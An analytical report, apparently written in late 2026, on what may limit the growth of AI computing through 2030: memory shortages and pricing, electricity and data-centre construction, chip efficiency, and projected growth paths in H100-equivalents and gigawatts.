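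These companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage, since worried customers sign long contracts. But they also have orders that support their forecasts. Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027, and Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026) reports that SK Hynix described its DRAM and HBM as sold out through 2029. If SK Hynix's signed agreements cover only somewhat more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, they do not fully support that claim.

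Some outside analysts expect the shortage to ease much sooner. The bank BNP Paribas thinks supply and demand will be close to balance by mid-2027. In late November, TrendForce predicted that ordinary DRAM prices would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *DRAM漲價潮恐反轉！集邦：2028年轉跌 悲觀情境提前至2027年底* (2026). In its pessimistic case, prices start falling a quarter earlier.

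TrendForce and SK Hynix disagree mostly about demand. SK Hynix assumes that AI demand will keep growing, while TrendForce expects data-centre construction to slow in 2028 because of limited electricity, stricter US policy and less financing for smaller cloud companies. If TrendForce is right, memory will become easier to buy in 2028 partly because these other constraints are slowing construction.

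Supply for some buyers may fall in the short term. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce expects total shipments to keep growing, so the cuts will probably fall on customers with less bargaining power than the large cloud companies.

### Patel's estimates of memory use

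Patel's figure of 170,000 DRAM wafers for each gigawatt of Rubin chips implies that AI already uses a large part of the world's memory production. DRAM makers process very roughly 2 million wafers a month, or 24 million a year. The world was adding perhaps 28 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, which at Patel's rate would take 4.8 million wafers, about 20% of the total. This estimate is rough because most of those chips were older than Rubin.

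Patel also estimates that about 30% of the 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft goes to memory. That would be about $220 billion based on their October plans. TrendForce expects DRAM revenue of $1.15 trillion in 2027, 69% more than in 2026, according to 民報's *DRAM漲價恐提前反轉 為何阿里巴巴、騰訊成變數？* (2026). That implies 2026 revenue of about $680 billion, so the four companies would account for nearly a third of it.

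At first sight, this doesn't fit Patel's estimate of wafers. Revenue of $680 billion from 24 million wafers is about $28,000 a wafer, so 170,000 wafers would cost $4.8 billion, only about 10% of the $50 billion he gives as the cost of a gigawatt.

Nvidia's profit probably explains most of the gap. Memory accounts for 30% of a data centre's cost if chips make up 60% of that cost, memory is half the cost of making a chip, and half of Nvidia's profit counts as memory spending. Patel acknowledges that Nvidia adds its own margin to the memory it buys. Cloud companies also buy a lot of memory for ordinary servers. The 30% is therefore plausible as a share of what buyers pay, but memory makers probably receive a much smaller share of the cost of each AI data centre.

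### What a doubling of memory prices would do

If memory is half the cost of making an accelerator, doubling its price raises the production cost by 50%. As with the B200, the effect on the selling price depends on what the seller does with its margin. Let *s* be memory's share of the production cost, *k* the factor by which memory prices rise and *m* the gross margin before the increase. If the seller adds only the extra cost, the accelerator's price rises by

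$$s(k-1)(1-m)$$

If the seller keeps the same percentage margin, the price rises by *s*(*k* − 1), whatever the margin is.

| Gross margin before the increase | Seller adds only the extra cost | Seller keeps its percentage margin |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (about Nvidia's on the B200) | 10% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 50% |
| None (a company making chips for itself at cost) | 50% | 50% |

The price of HBM per gigabit could realistically double. The 192 gigabytes in a B200 cost about $1.90 a gigabit. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, or 1.6 to 2.9 times as much, although HBM4 is also faster.

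Suppose memory prices double over two years in which computing per dollar would otherwise have improved by 40% a year. If Nvidia raises its prices only enough to cover the extra cost, the improvement slows to about 33% a year. If Nvidia keeps its percentage margin, the improvement slows to 14% a year. Nvidia's pricing therefore matters more to buyers than the cost of the memory. As long as accelerators are scarce, Nvidia has little need to accept a lower margin.

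The cost of a whole data centre rises by less. By Patel's figures, a doubling would add about 10% if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost and 30% if it kept its margin. A company with a fixed budget would then get 9% to 23% less capacity.

### Ways to use less memory

Nvidia may respond to the shortage by putting less memory in each chip. IT之家 reports that Nvidia is considering memory stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50% more chips. HBM would cost 10% to 20% more per gigabit, because the base layer of each stack costs the same however many layers sit on top, but the memory in each chip would still cost 20% to 27% less.

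The processor could keep the same number of connections to each stack, so bandwidth need not fall. But there would be less room for the KV cache, so each chip could serve fewer long conversations at once. Some of the extra chips would only make up for this lost capacity.

Taller memory stacks give each accelerator more memory without using more of its edge, but they use more wafers. Getting more bits from each wafer requires smaller memory cells. A DRAM cell now covers about six squares, each as wide as the smallest feature the factory can print. Memory makers plan to reduce this to four, which would fit up to 1.5 times as many cells in the same area.

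Memory makers later plan to introduce 3D DRAM, which builds many layers of cells within one chip, whereas HBM stacks finished chips. Each EUV pass would then produce far more bits. Patel thinks 3D DRAM is very likely to work and expects it at the end of the decade or early in the next. Factories would need many new deposition and etching machines, so 3D DRAM will probably come too late to add much supply before 2030.

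AI developers can also get more work from each chip by changing their models and how they run them. Patel says GPT-5.4 uses fewer of its parameters for each token than GPT-4 did, which makes it cheaper to run. But developers often use these savings to offer longer conversations or serve more customers.

Patel's interviewer suggested that agents working alone for hours might not need HBM. Patel replied that, even on HBM, Anthropic could already cut the price of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of four or five by running it at about half speed, but doesn't because customers don't want to wait. Customers might accept slower models if memory became expensive enough, at least for work that can run overnight.

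### Price or quantity

In 2026, the memory shortage mainly raised prices. DRAM prices multiplied, but the world's AI computing power kept growing quickly, and much of the shortfall fell on consumer electronics. When Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for server DRAM late in the year, North American cloud companies bought most of the freed supply.

Memory supply will probably limit the number of accelerators somewhat in 2027, since Samsung's customers want more HBM than it can sell them. Nvidia's reported plan for shorter HBM stacks suggests that chip designers would rather reduce the memory in each accelerator than sell fewer accelerators. Slower improvement in computing per dollar and somewhat less memory per chip are therefore more likely in 2027 than a large cut in the number of chips.

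After that, the outcome depends on how fast AI grows. The table below shows the share of the world's DRAM wafers that AI would need, starting from 20% in 2026. It uses Patel's figure of 170,000 wafers per gigawatt and assumes total wafer production grows 10% a year.

| Yearly growth in gigawatts added | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 37% | 50% | 69% |
| 100% | 36% | 66% | more than 100% | more than 100% |

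If additions double every year, memory becomes a hard limit in 2028 or 2029. Consumer devices made up more than half of memory demand in early 2026, so AI could not reach a two-thirds share without taking most of their supply. If additions grow by 50% a year, AI reaches that share around 2030, and smaller memory cells could delay it. SK Hynix's forecast of a shortage through 2030 is therefore believable if AI investment stays close to its recent pace. If investment slows as TrendForce expects, memory should stop holding back accelerators in 2028, when the new factories are running.

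## Whether electricity and construction will set the limit

A company that has its accelerators still needs a building with enough power and cooling to run them. In 2025 many analysts expected a shortage of such buildings to be the main limit on AI in the United States. Companies have since opened several sites of around a gigawatt, usually some months late, and some installed their own gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies can afford expensive sources of it. It is less clear that they can keep getting enough if the amount of capacity they want to add nearly doubles every year.

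### How much power AI needs

Forecasts of AI's power use are easy to confuse with forecasts for all data centres, which also run websites, email and company software. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published studies of both. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that all US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. That is an average of 20 gigawatts. *The AI Power Surge* puts generative AI alone at about 4 gigawatts in 2024.

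AI's share has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. By late November 2026, the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks could draw 20.4 gigawatts, including 15.7 gigawatts for the computers themselves (IT power). Its database covered about 44% of the world's AI computing in September. If the 99 sites now hold about half of it, the world total is around 40 gigawatts.

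The next table compares forecasts. *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky's (2026) overview for Epoch AI, contains the highest AI-only figure. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* includes the International Energy Agency (IEA) scenario.

| Forecast | What it covers | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI in the US | at least 50 GW by 2028 |
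| CSIS, fastest of three scenarios | Generative AI in the US | 84 GW in 2030 |
| Ostrovsky, if the trend continues | AI data centres in the US | 100 GW in 2030 |
| Lawrence Berkeley, 2024 | All US data centres | 74 to 132 GW in 2028 |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS | US data centres of all kinds in development | over 80 GW by 2030 |
| IEA | All data centres worldwide | 3% of the world's electricity in 2030 |

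The IEA scenario is much lower than the others. Data centres would use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, and AI sites would account for about half of that. If the world uses about 32,000 terawatt-hours that year, AI sites would draw an average of 55 gigawatts. Data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity, so AI would need 70 to 90 gigawatts of capacity worldwide, less than Ostrovsky expects for the US alone. The world's AI capacity would have to grow only about 1.2-fold a year from late 2025 to reach that level.

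Confusing capacity with consumption can also produce errors. CSIS says the 80 gigawatts in development could use over 800 terawatt-hours a year, but 80 gigawatts running continuously would use only 700. At the usual 60–80% of capacity, they would use 420 to 560.

### The case that power runs short first

CSIS argued in 2025 that electricity was already the binding constraint on AI computing in the US. Developers cared most about what it calls speed-to-power, the time a site waits for its electricity supply. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait could be as long as seven years. According to CSIS, the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough power for the chips they already had.

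The shortage is hard to see in the usual statistics, because US generating capacity has grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010. Much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which may produce little when demand peaks. PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, therefore counts only part of each plant's maximum output: 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. By these ratings, replacing one gigawatt of coal takes about 6.5 gigawatts of solar. CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country and found that capacity available at peak times had stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen.

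This did little harm while electricity demand was flat. Now each new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. New plants also have to make up for retiring ones before they can meet new demand, so delaying the retirement of coal plants helps data centres in the short run.

Building new power plants is slow. In 2023, the median wait for new projects was over five years. Transformers had years-long order backlogs. The three main makers of large gas turbines, GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi, had orders stretching past 2028, and CSIS estimated that a gas plant with turbines ordered in 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030.

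Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the US has enough electricity but struggles to deliver it to data centres. Epoch AI expected power to run short first in its 2024 study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, but in December 2025 it published an article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

Grid forecasts may also overstate demand. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", projects that request power without firm plans to build. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Load Growth Irrational Exuberance Crashes Into DeepSeek* cites an analysis suggesting that data centres would add only a third of the demand that PJM forecast. If so, many projects in the queue for power will never use it, though they still delay developers who are ready to build.

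### Local opposition and the Texas pause

Residents and local governments can also stop a project that already has power and funding. In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission postponed a decision on an Amazon data centre because of unanswered questions. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls. Nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods.

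Electricity bills are another source of opposition, though the evidence that data centres raise them is mixed. States with many data centres often had smaller price rises than the national average from 2020 to 2025. But in the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Ostrovsky notes that some observers blame PJM's forecasts instead, since prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

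Texas, which developers had treated as the easy place to build, paused data-centre approvals in August 2026. Patel said in March that developers could skip a lot of red tape there, and CSIS praised the state's fast grid connections. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, more than any other state.

Texas's pause on approvals doesn't seem to have stopped work on sites already under way. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the Abilene site that Oracle runs for OpenAI grew from 618 to 824 megawatts on 1 November. A pause mostly affects capacity that would open a year or more later. If Texas lifts it soon, the effect on US capacity in 2027 should be small. A long pause would push projects into states where connections take longer.

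### Generating power on site

Patel accepts that grid connections are slow but thinks developers will get the power anyway. Combined-cycle gas plants, which are large and efficient, depend on three turbine makers, but data centres can also run on smaller turbines, turbines derived from aircraft engines, diesel-type piston engines, ship engines or fuel cells. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment and has counted hundreds of gigawatts of orders for data centres. Patel expects about half of the capacity added towards 2030 to be "behind the meter", meaning that the data centre gets its power without going through the public grid.

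Some data centres already use on-site generators. xAI opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days with the help of gas turbines. The cloud company Nebius is using ship engines at a New Jersey site that serves Microsoft. Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* reports that Amazon and Meta are building large gas plants beside their biggest data centres while still buying renewable energy.

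On-site power requires more equipment than the size of the data centre suggests. Patel counts gigawatts of IT power and adds 20–30% for cooling and electrical losses. He also says that PJM plans for roughly 20% spare capacity and runs its turbines at 90% of their maximum. If a developer with its own power plant allowed for all of this, one gigawatt of computers would need about

$$\frac{1.25 \times 1.2}{0.9} \approx 1.7 \text{ gigawatts}$$

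of generators, or 1.5 gigawatts without the last allowance. Patel's interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that the three large turbine makers could produce 60 gigawatts a year. Even if AI took all of it, that would support only 35 to 40 gigawatts of computers. The world was adding perhaps 28 gigawatts in 2026, so the smaller manufacturers have to supply much of any further growth.

Orders are also weaker evidence than deliveries. The smaller engines are simpler to make than advanced chips, and Patel thinks carmakers' suppliers have spare capacity they could convert. But nobody has yet delivered hundreds of gigawatts of these engines.

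### Using the grid's spare capacity

Grid operators build enough capacity for the hottest days of the year, which leaves much of it idle the rest of the time. Patel estimates that batteries or rarely used backup plants could cover those peaks and free about 20% of the US grid, around 200 gigawatts, for data centres.

Data centres could get part of the same benefit by using less power at peak times. Ostrovsky reports that cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25% in this way, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours, would free 76 gigawatts. At Patel's rough rent of $10 billion a year for a gigawatt, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $25 million in computing time each year, which is very little if it might otherwise wait years.

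Operators don't yet routinely cut their power use when the grid is strained, for technical and regulatory reasons. A large training run is hard to interrupt, customers expect their software to work on hot afternoons, and utilities need confidence that a data centre will reduce its use. According to Latitude Media, Google has gone furthest. It uses batteries to smooth spikes in demand and hired Tyler Norris, a Duke University researcher whose paper drew attention to the grid's spare capacity. Flexible use also works only where local lines can carry the extra power, so the national total for spare capacity overstates what is available in crowded areas such as Northern Virginia.

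### Electricity's share of the cost

Developers accept expensive power because chips cost so much more. Take a data centre with one gigawatt of IT power that costs $50 billion, Patel's estimate. Assume that everything in it lasts five years, that cooling and losses add 30% to its power use, and that it runs at 80% of capacity on average. In a year it uses

$$1{,}000 \times 1.3 \times 0.8 \times 8{,}760 \approx 9.1 \text{ million megawatt-hours}$$

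At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $730 million a year, while the capital costs $10 billion a year before interest. The table shows how electricity's share of the combined cost changes with the electricity price and the lifetime of the equipment.

| Power price per kWh | Electricity per year | Share of yearly cost, 5-year life | Share of yearly cost, 3-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
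| 8 cents | $0.73bn | 7% | 4% |
| 16 cents | $1.46bn | 13% | 8% |
| 24 cents | $2.19bn | 18% | 12% |

Buildings and power equipment last longer than chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts buildings and power equipment at about a third of the cost of a site. If they last 20 years and the chips last five, electricity's share of costs, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, rises to about 9%. Including interest would lower that share.

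Delay is far more expensive than electricity. At $10 billion a year, a finished gigawatt of data-centre capacity that stands idle for a month wastes about $830 million. Doubling the price of electricity for a whole year would add less than that. A developer that can open one month sooner should therefore be willing to pay 16 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8 for the first year.

The same applies to generators. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 a kilowatt, and Patel thinks developers could pay up to $3,500 a kilowatt for generators they can get sooner. For 1.3 gigawatts, the difference is $2.6 billion, or 5% of the cost of the data centre.

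This evidence shows that developers will outbid almost anyone for power, but not how much equipment manufacturers will deliver by a given date. When turbine factories are at full capacity, a developer who pays more only moves ahead of another buyer, and total supply doesn't grow until manufacturers expand.

### Colossus 2 and New Carlisle

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, shows how fast a developer can build when it doesn't wait for grid power. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which combines satellite images with company filings.

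| Date | Progress | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing begins beside an existing building | 0 |
| September 2025 | Batteries connected, gas turbines in place but not fully connected | 0 |
| October 2025 | First group of chips running | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | Second group running | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Third expansion running | 946 MW |
| November 2026 | Latest estimate | 1,246 MW |
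| February 2027 | Third building complete (projection) | 1,531 MW |

The first 239 megawatts took less than eight months, and the site reached 946 megawatts in under 16 months. The company put the gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

Companies can claim far more capacity than they have built. Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt when a satellite image showed only enough cooling for about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI's power estimates are also approximate, with about 80% falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

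Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, where work began on bare land in February 2024, took longer. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that it had 398 megawatts running after 16 months, 910 after 25 months and 1,037 by October 2026. The next 14 buildings should add almost 900 megawatts in March 2028, about 22 months after satellite images showed their first foundations. A year is therefore enough to open the first part of a large site, but a full gigawatt usually takes longer. In November 2025, Epoch AI put the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt at 1 to 3.6 years, but the one-year figure was xAI's planned schedule for Colossus 2, which the site did not meet.

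### Announced dates and actual openings

In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when each of five sites would pass one gigawatt of facility power, which includes cooling. To measure delays more widely, the next table compares those dates with Epoch AI's later estimates. It converts IT power to facility power using Epoch AI's usual factors of 1.2 to 1.4.

| Site | Predicted date | Facility power in November 2026 | Passed 1 GW |
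|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 1.2 to 1.5 GW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 1.5 to 1.7 GW | by mid-June 2026 |
| Fayetteville, near Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | 0.8 to 0.9 GW | not yet |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.8 to 0.9 GW | not yet |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 1.0 to 1.2 GW | about November 2026 |

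Three sites were about two to four months late, and two were at least six months late. Changes in Epoch AI's estimates may explain part of the delay. Still, every site was late, so a forecaster should add several months to projected opening dates.

Epoch AI's forecasts from June 2026 did somewhat better over a shorter period. Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents about two weeks early, and Abilene reached a million on the predicted day. New Carlisle's latest expansion was four months late. Prometheus was forecast to have a million by October but had 770,000 in late November. QTS's Cedar Rapids site was due to reach nearly a million in mid-November but was not among the five largest sites at the end of the month. Epoch AI has also cut its projection for the finished site from 3.7 million to 2.3 million, which makes the record sizes expected for late 2027 less certain.

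The gap between announcements and construction is larger. In September 2025, OpenAI said that its site in Lordstown, Ohio, was on track to operate in 2026, and that this site and another in Milam County, Texas, could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months. Neither had any chips running in early 2026. Both are part of Stargate, a $500 billion programme with seven US sites. In April 2026 only the Abilene site was operating, with 0.3 gigawatts, though Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found active development at all seven and projected more than 9 gigawatts by 2029.

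### Chips waiting for buildings

Meanwhile, some accelerators sit in storage. Patel said in March 2026 that data-centre delays had affected Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Installation is also slow. Some cloud companies take six months to get GPUs running, and about 15% of Blackwell chips have to be reseated or sent back for repair. Data centres can therefore open late for reasons other than a lack of electricity.

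Component prices suggest that few chips waited long to be plugged in during 2026. If buyers had many accelerators they couldn't plug in, they would have had little reason to pay several times more for memory or to book years of TSMC's output. This evidence is only indirect, though, because they may have been buying for buildings that will open in 2027.

Workers could become scarce sooner than machines. The 1.2-gigawatt Abilene project had about 5,000 people on site. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts in a year would take more than 400,000. Patel's interviewer said the US has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a huge constraint and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. He thinks developers will respond by ordering large ready-made sections from factories in Asia, including whole rows of servers with wiring and cooling already connected. This would move much of the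 work away from the site, but manufacturers have only begun to make such sections.

### More computing from each watt

Better chips reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing. Epoch AI says that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year. Its figures for the largest sites imply a similar rate of 43%, because record computing power doubles every seven months and record electrical power every ten. CSIS assumes about 33% in its model, and Dean's forecast implies 24%. From the H100 to the B300, efficiency improved by 13% to 31% a year, which is slower than most of these rates.

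The chips that companies install today already differ a lot in how much power they use per unit of computing capacity. The table divides IT power by computing capacity, with capacity measured by 8-bit speed. CSIS's figure for 2024 was 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

| Site | Main chips | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, China (Huawei) | Huawei Ascend | 2.1 kW |
| New Carlisle, existing buildings | Amazon Trainium2 | 1.27 kW |
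| New Carlisle, buildings due in 2028 | Amazon Trainium3 | 0.96 kW |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 0.85 kW |
| Abilene | mostly Nvidia B300 | 0.81 kW |
| Lake Mariner, for Anthropic | Google TPU v7 | 0.72 kW |

CSIS's fastest scenario depends heavily on the fall in power use per H100-equivalent. In that scenario, US companies buy 159 million H100-equivalents in 2030 at 249 watts each, which would need about 40 gigawatts. At the 2024 level of 1,400 watts, the same purchases would need 223 gigawatts.

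If *C* is the yearly growth factor of new computing and *e* that of computing per watt, the power needed for each year's additions grows by

$$\frac{C}{e}$$

With the amount of computing added each year growing 2.5-fold annually, the power capacity added each year has to grow 1.8-fold if efficiency improves by 40% a year, and twofold if it improves by 25%. Better chips therefore slow the growth in power demand considerably, but demand still rises fast.

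The relief also comes only with new chips, which an owner with a fixed power supply can install in place of old ones. A gigawatt runs about 710,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. With chips like those at Abilene, the same gigawatt would provide 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 1.7 times as much computing capacity, without a larger grid connection. Replacing chips was seldom attractive in 2026, because H100s were still earning high rents and new chips were scarce. Owners have more reason to replace them where power is the tighter limit, although older buildings may need new cooling for racks that draw well over 100 kilowatts.

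### Which years and regions are most exposed

In 2025 and 2026, electricity limited data-centre growth in particular places more than in the US as a whole. Northern Virginia had the worst delays. Developers of training sites, which don't need to be near users, could go to states with more power or bring their own generators. Amazon added 3.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in the 12 months before Latitude Media's 2025 report, and Microsoft added 2 gigawatts.

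Power is most likely to limit data-centre growth nationwide in 2027 and 2028. Patel expected the US to add 20 gigawatts of IT power in 2026. If this grows 1.8- to 2-fold a year, in line with the recent trend in computing, the US will need to add 64 to 80 gigawatts in 2028. Meeting that need entirely with new generators would require building roughly 95 to 135 gigawatts of capacity in one year. During the gas boom of 2001 to 2005, companies built about 44 gigawatts of gas plants a year. Most of the large turbines ordered in 2025 won't be running by 2028. Flexible power use could free 76 gigawatts, but only once.

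Slower growth would be much easier to supply with electricity. If additions of IT power grow by a third each year, they will reach about 36 gigawatts in 2028 and need 53 to 59 gigawatts of generators. Gas plants, small engines, and solar power with batteries could plausibly provide this, with flexible use of electricity covering some delays. If investment grows much more slowly than in 2026, electricity will probably not be a national limit, though some regions will still have long queues.

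Towards 2030, manufacturers will have had time to expand, and more of the turbines already on order will be running. Chip factories take longer to build and have fewer substitutes for their machines, so a shortage of chips is then more likely than a shortage of power to limit growth. The main risk to this judgement is political. Texas has shown that even a state that welcomed data centres can stop approving them, and developers with money can get engines to generate power more easily than they can get permits.

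China is the most important exception outside the US. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there took energy for granted, according to Fortune (2025). China connected 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the US, according to figures in Delaware Valley Journal. Most of it was wind and solar, but the 54 gigawatts of coal and gas exceeded everything the US added. China's limit is chips, because plentiful electricity lets Chinese companies run less efficient ones, but they still have to obtain enough of them. At Horinger's efficiency, a gigawatt of IT power supports fewer than half a million H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.2 million at Colossus 2.

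## What the competing growth rates mean for 2030

Five years of compounding turns fairly small differences between the forecasts' yearly growth rates into large differences by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. By the end of 2030, that stock will be 98 times as large if it grows 2.5-fold a year and 391 times as large if it grows 3.3-fold a year.

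### Three paths from 20 million H100-equivalents

A third path allows for the limits on chipmaking, money and lead times. It follows Europe 2031, whose forecast of 370 gigawatts at the end of 2031, with growth of 1.25-fold in the last year, implies about 300 at the end of 2030. That is ten times the 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If computing per watt also improves 1.35-fold a year, the stock grows by a factor of

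$$10 \times 1.35^5 \approx 45$$

This total does not show the growth in individual years. In the table below, growth on the slowing path starts at 2.6-fold, the rate for the year to mid-2026, and falls steadily. Figures are in millions of H100-equivalents, with chips counted when sold and no adjustment for retirements.

| End of year | 3.3-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | Slowing path | Growth on the slowing path |
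|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 20 | 20 | |
| 2026 | 66 | 50 | 52 | 2.6-fold |
| 2027 | 218 | 125 | 125 | 2.4-fold |
| 2028 | 719 | 313 | 262 | 2.1-fold |
| 2029 | 2,370 | 780 | 498 | 1.9-fold |
| 2030 | 7,830 | 1,950 | 896 | 1.8-fold |

The slowing path and the 2.5-fold path are almost identical until the end of 2027, so nobody will be able to tell them apart from the stock alone until some way into 2028. Additions would differ earlier, but only slightly, growing about 2.3-fold in 2027 on the slowing path instead of 2.5-fold.

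The 3.3-fold path already looks too high. Companies had bought roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, about 7 million of them in the third quarter. To reach the 66 million on that path by December, they would have to buy another 26 million in the fourth quarter. Returning to 3.3-fold growth would take another surge like that of 2023.

### The same build-out in gigawatts

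OpenAI's capacity has grown faster in H100-equivalents than in gigawatts. By OpenAI's own figures, its data-centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, or about 3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from 103,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents over the same two years, or about 4-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that computing power per gigawatt rose by about a third a year, close to the 1.35-fold annual increase assumed here.

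The unit also changes how countries compare. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI computing at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips are less efficient.

The next table converts the three paths into gigawatts, starting from 30 at the end of 2025.

| Path | Growth a year in H100-equivalents | Growth a year in gigawatts | AI power at the end of 2030 | Power added in 2030 |
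|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.4-fold | 2,600 GW | 1,550 GW |
| Steady 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 650 GW | 300 GW |
| Slowing (average) | 2.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 300 GW | 75 GW |

The first row's projection is hard to believe because AI would need about twice the generating capacity of the whole United States, which Dean puts at 1,280 gigawatts.

The 2.5-fold path would need 300 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, its last year. On ASML's current plans, with faster new machines, chipmakers could supply about 240 gigawatts that year if AI used every EUV machine in the world. If computing per watt improved 1.43-fold a year, as it has at the largest sites, the path would need 210 gigawatts, which is still nearly 90% of the EUV capacity. These figures depend on Patel's estimate of the EUV passes needed for each gigawatt, which could be wrong by about a third.

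The spending required also makes the slowing path look more likely. At $50 billion a gigawatt, the 2.5-fold path costs $15 trillion in 2030, so spending would have to almost double every year from about $1 trillion in 2026. The slowing path costs $3.75 trillion in 2030, which requires spending to grow about 40% a year. That is still fast, but it is close to the growth Fitzgerald expects in spending by the four largest buyers in 2027.

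### Which assumption matters most

The table below changes the assumptions of the slowing path one at a time. The low gigawatt figure is the midpoint of the 70 to 90 GW range that the IEA scenario implies, and the high figure is the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast.

| Assumption | Low | High | Stock in 2030 (millions of H100-equivalents) | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting stock | 16 million running | 20 million sold | 720 to 900 | 1.25 |
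| Yearly gain in computing per watt | 1.24-fold | 1.43-fold | 590 to 1,200 | 2.0 |
| AI power at the end of 2030 | 80 GW | 435 GW | 240 to 1,300 | 5.4 |

The amount of capacity companies build matters most by a wide margin, and disputes about the starting stock matter little by comparison. The IEA figure is probably too low, since the world total was already around 40 gigawatts in November 2026. Even doubling the IEA figure to 160 gigawatts leaves a 2.7-fold range in capacity, which is wider than the range from chip efficiency.

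The date of a slowdown matters about as much as its size. If the stock follows the 2.5-fold path through 2027 and additions then stop growing, it reaches 350 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. If additions stop growing after 2028, it reaches about 690 million, and after 2029, 1,250 million. Each extra year of fast growth roughly doubles the result, so two forecasters who both expect a slowdown but date it two years apart can differ by a factor of almost four about 2030.

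### The leading developers' share

A single developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's, because

$$\text{developer's growth} = \text{world growth} \times \text{growth of its share}$$

In the AI 2027 forecast, Dean expects the world's AI computing to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5-fold a year, so the leader's computing grows 3.4-fold a year. He uses OpenAI as a stand-in for the leader and expects its share to rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027.

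The first year of that forecast went about as Dean expected. OpenAI had about 5.6% of all the computing power sold by the end of 2024 and 8.7% a year later. That is a 1.56-fold rise, though the figure is approximate because the two totals come from different editions of Epoch AI's data. The next two years look plausible too. If OpenAI has 12 gigawatts in 2027, in line with its own forecast, and computing power per gigawatt keeps improving by about a third a year, it will have about 20 million H100-equivalents, the top of Dean's range for the leading company.

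Epoch AI published estimates for five developers in September 2026. The last column below shows each estimate divided by the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running.

| Developer, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
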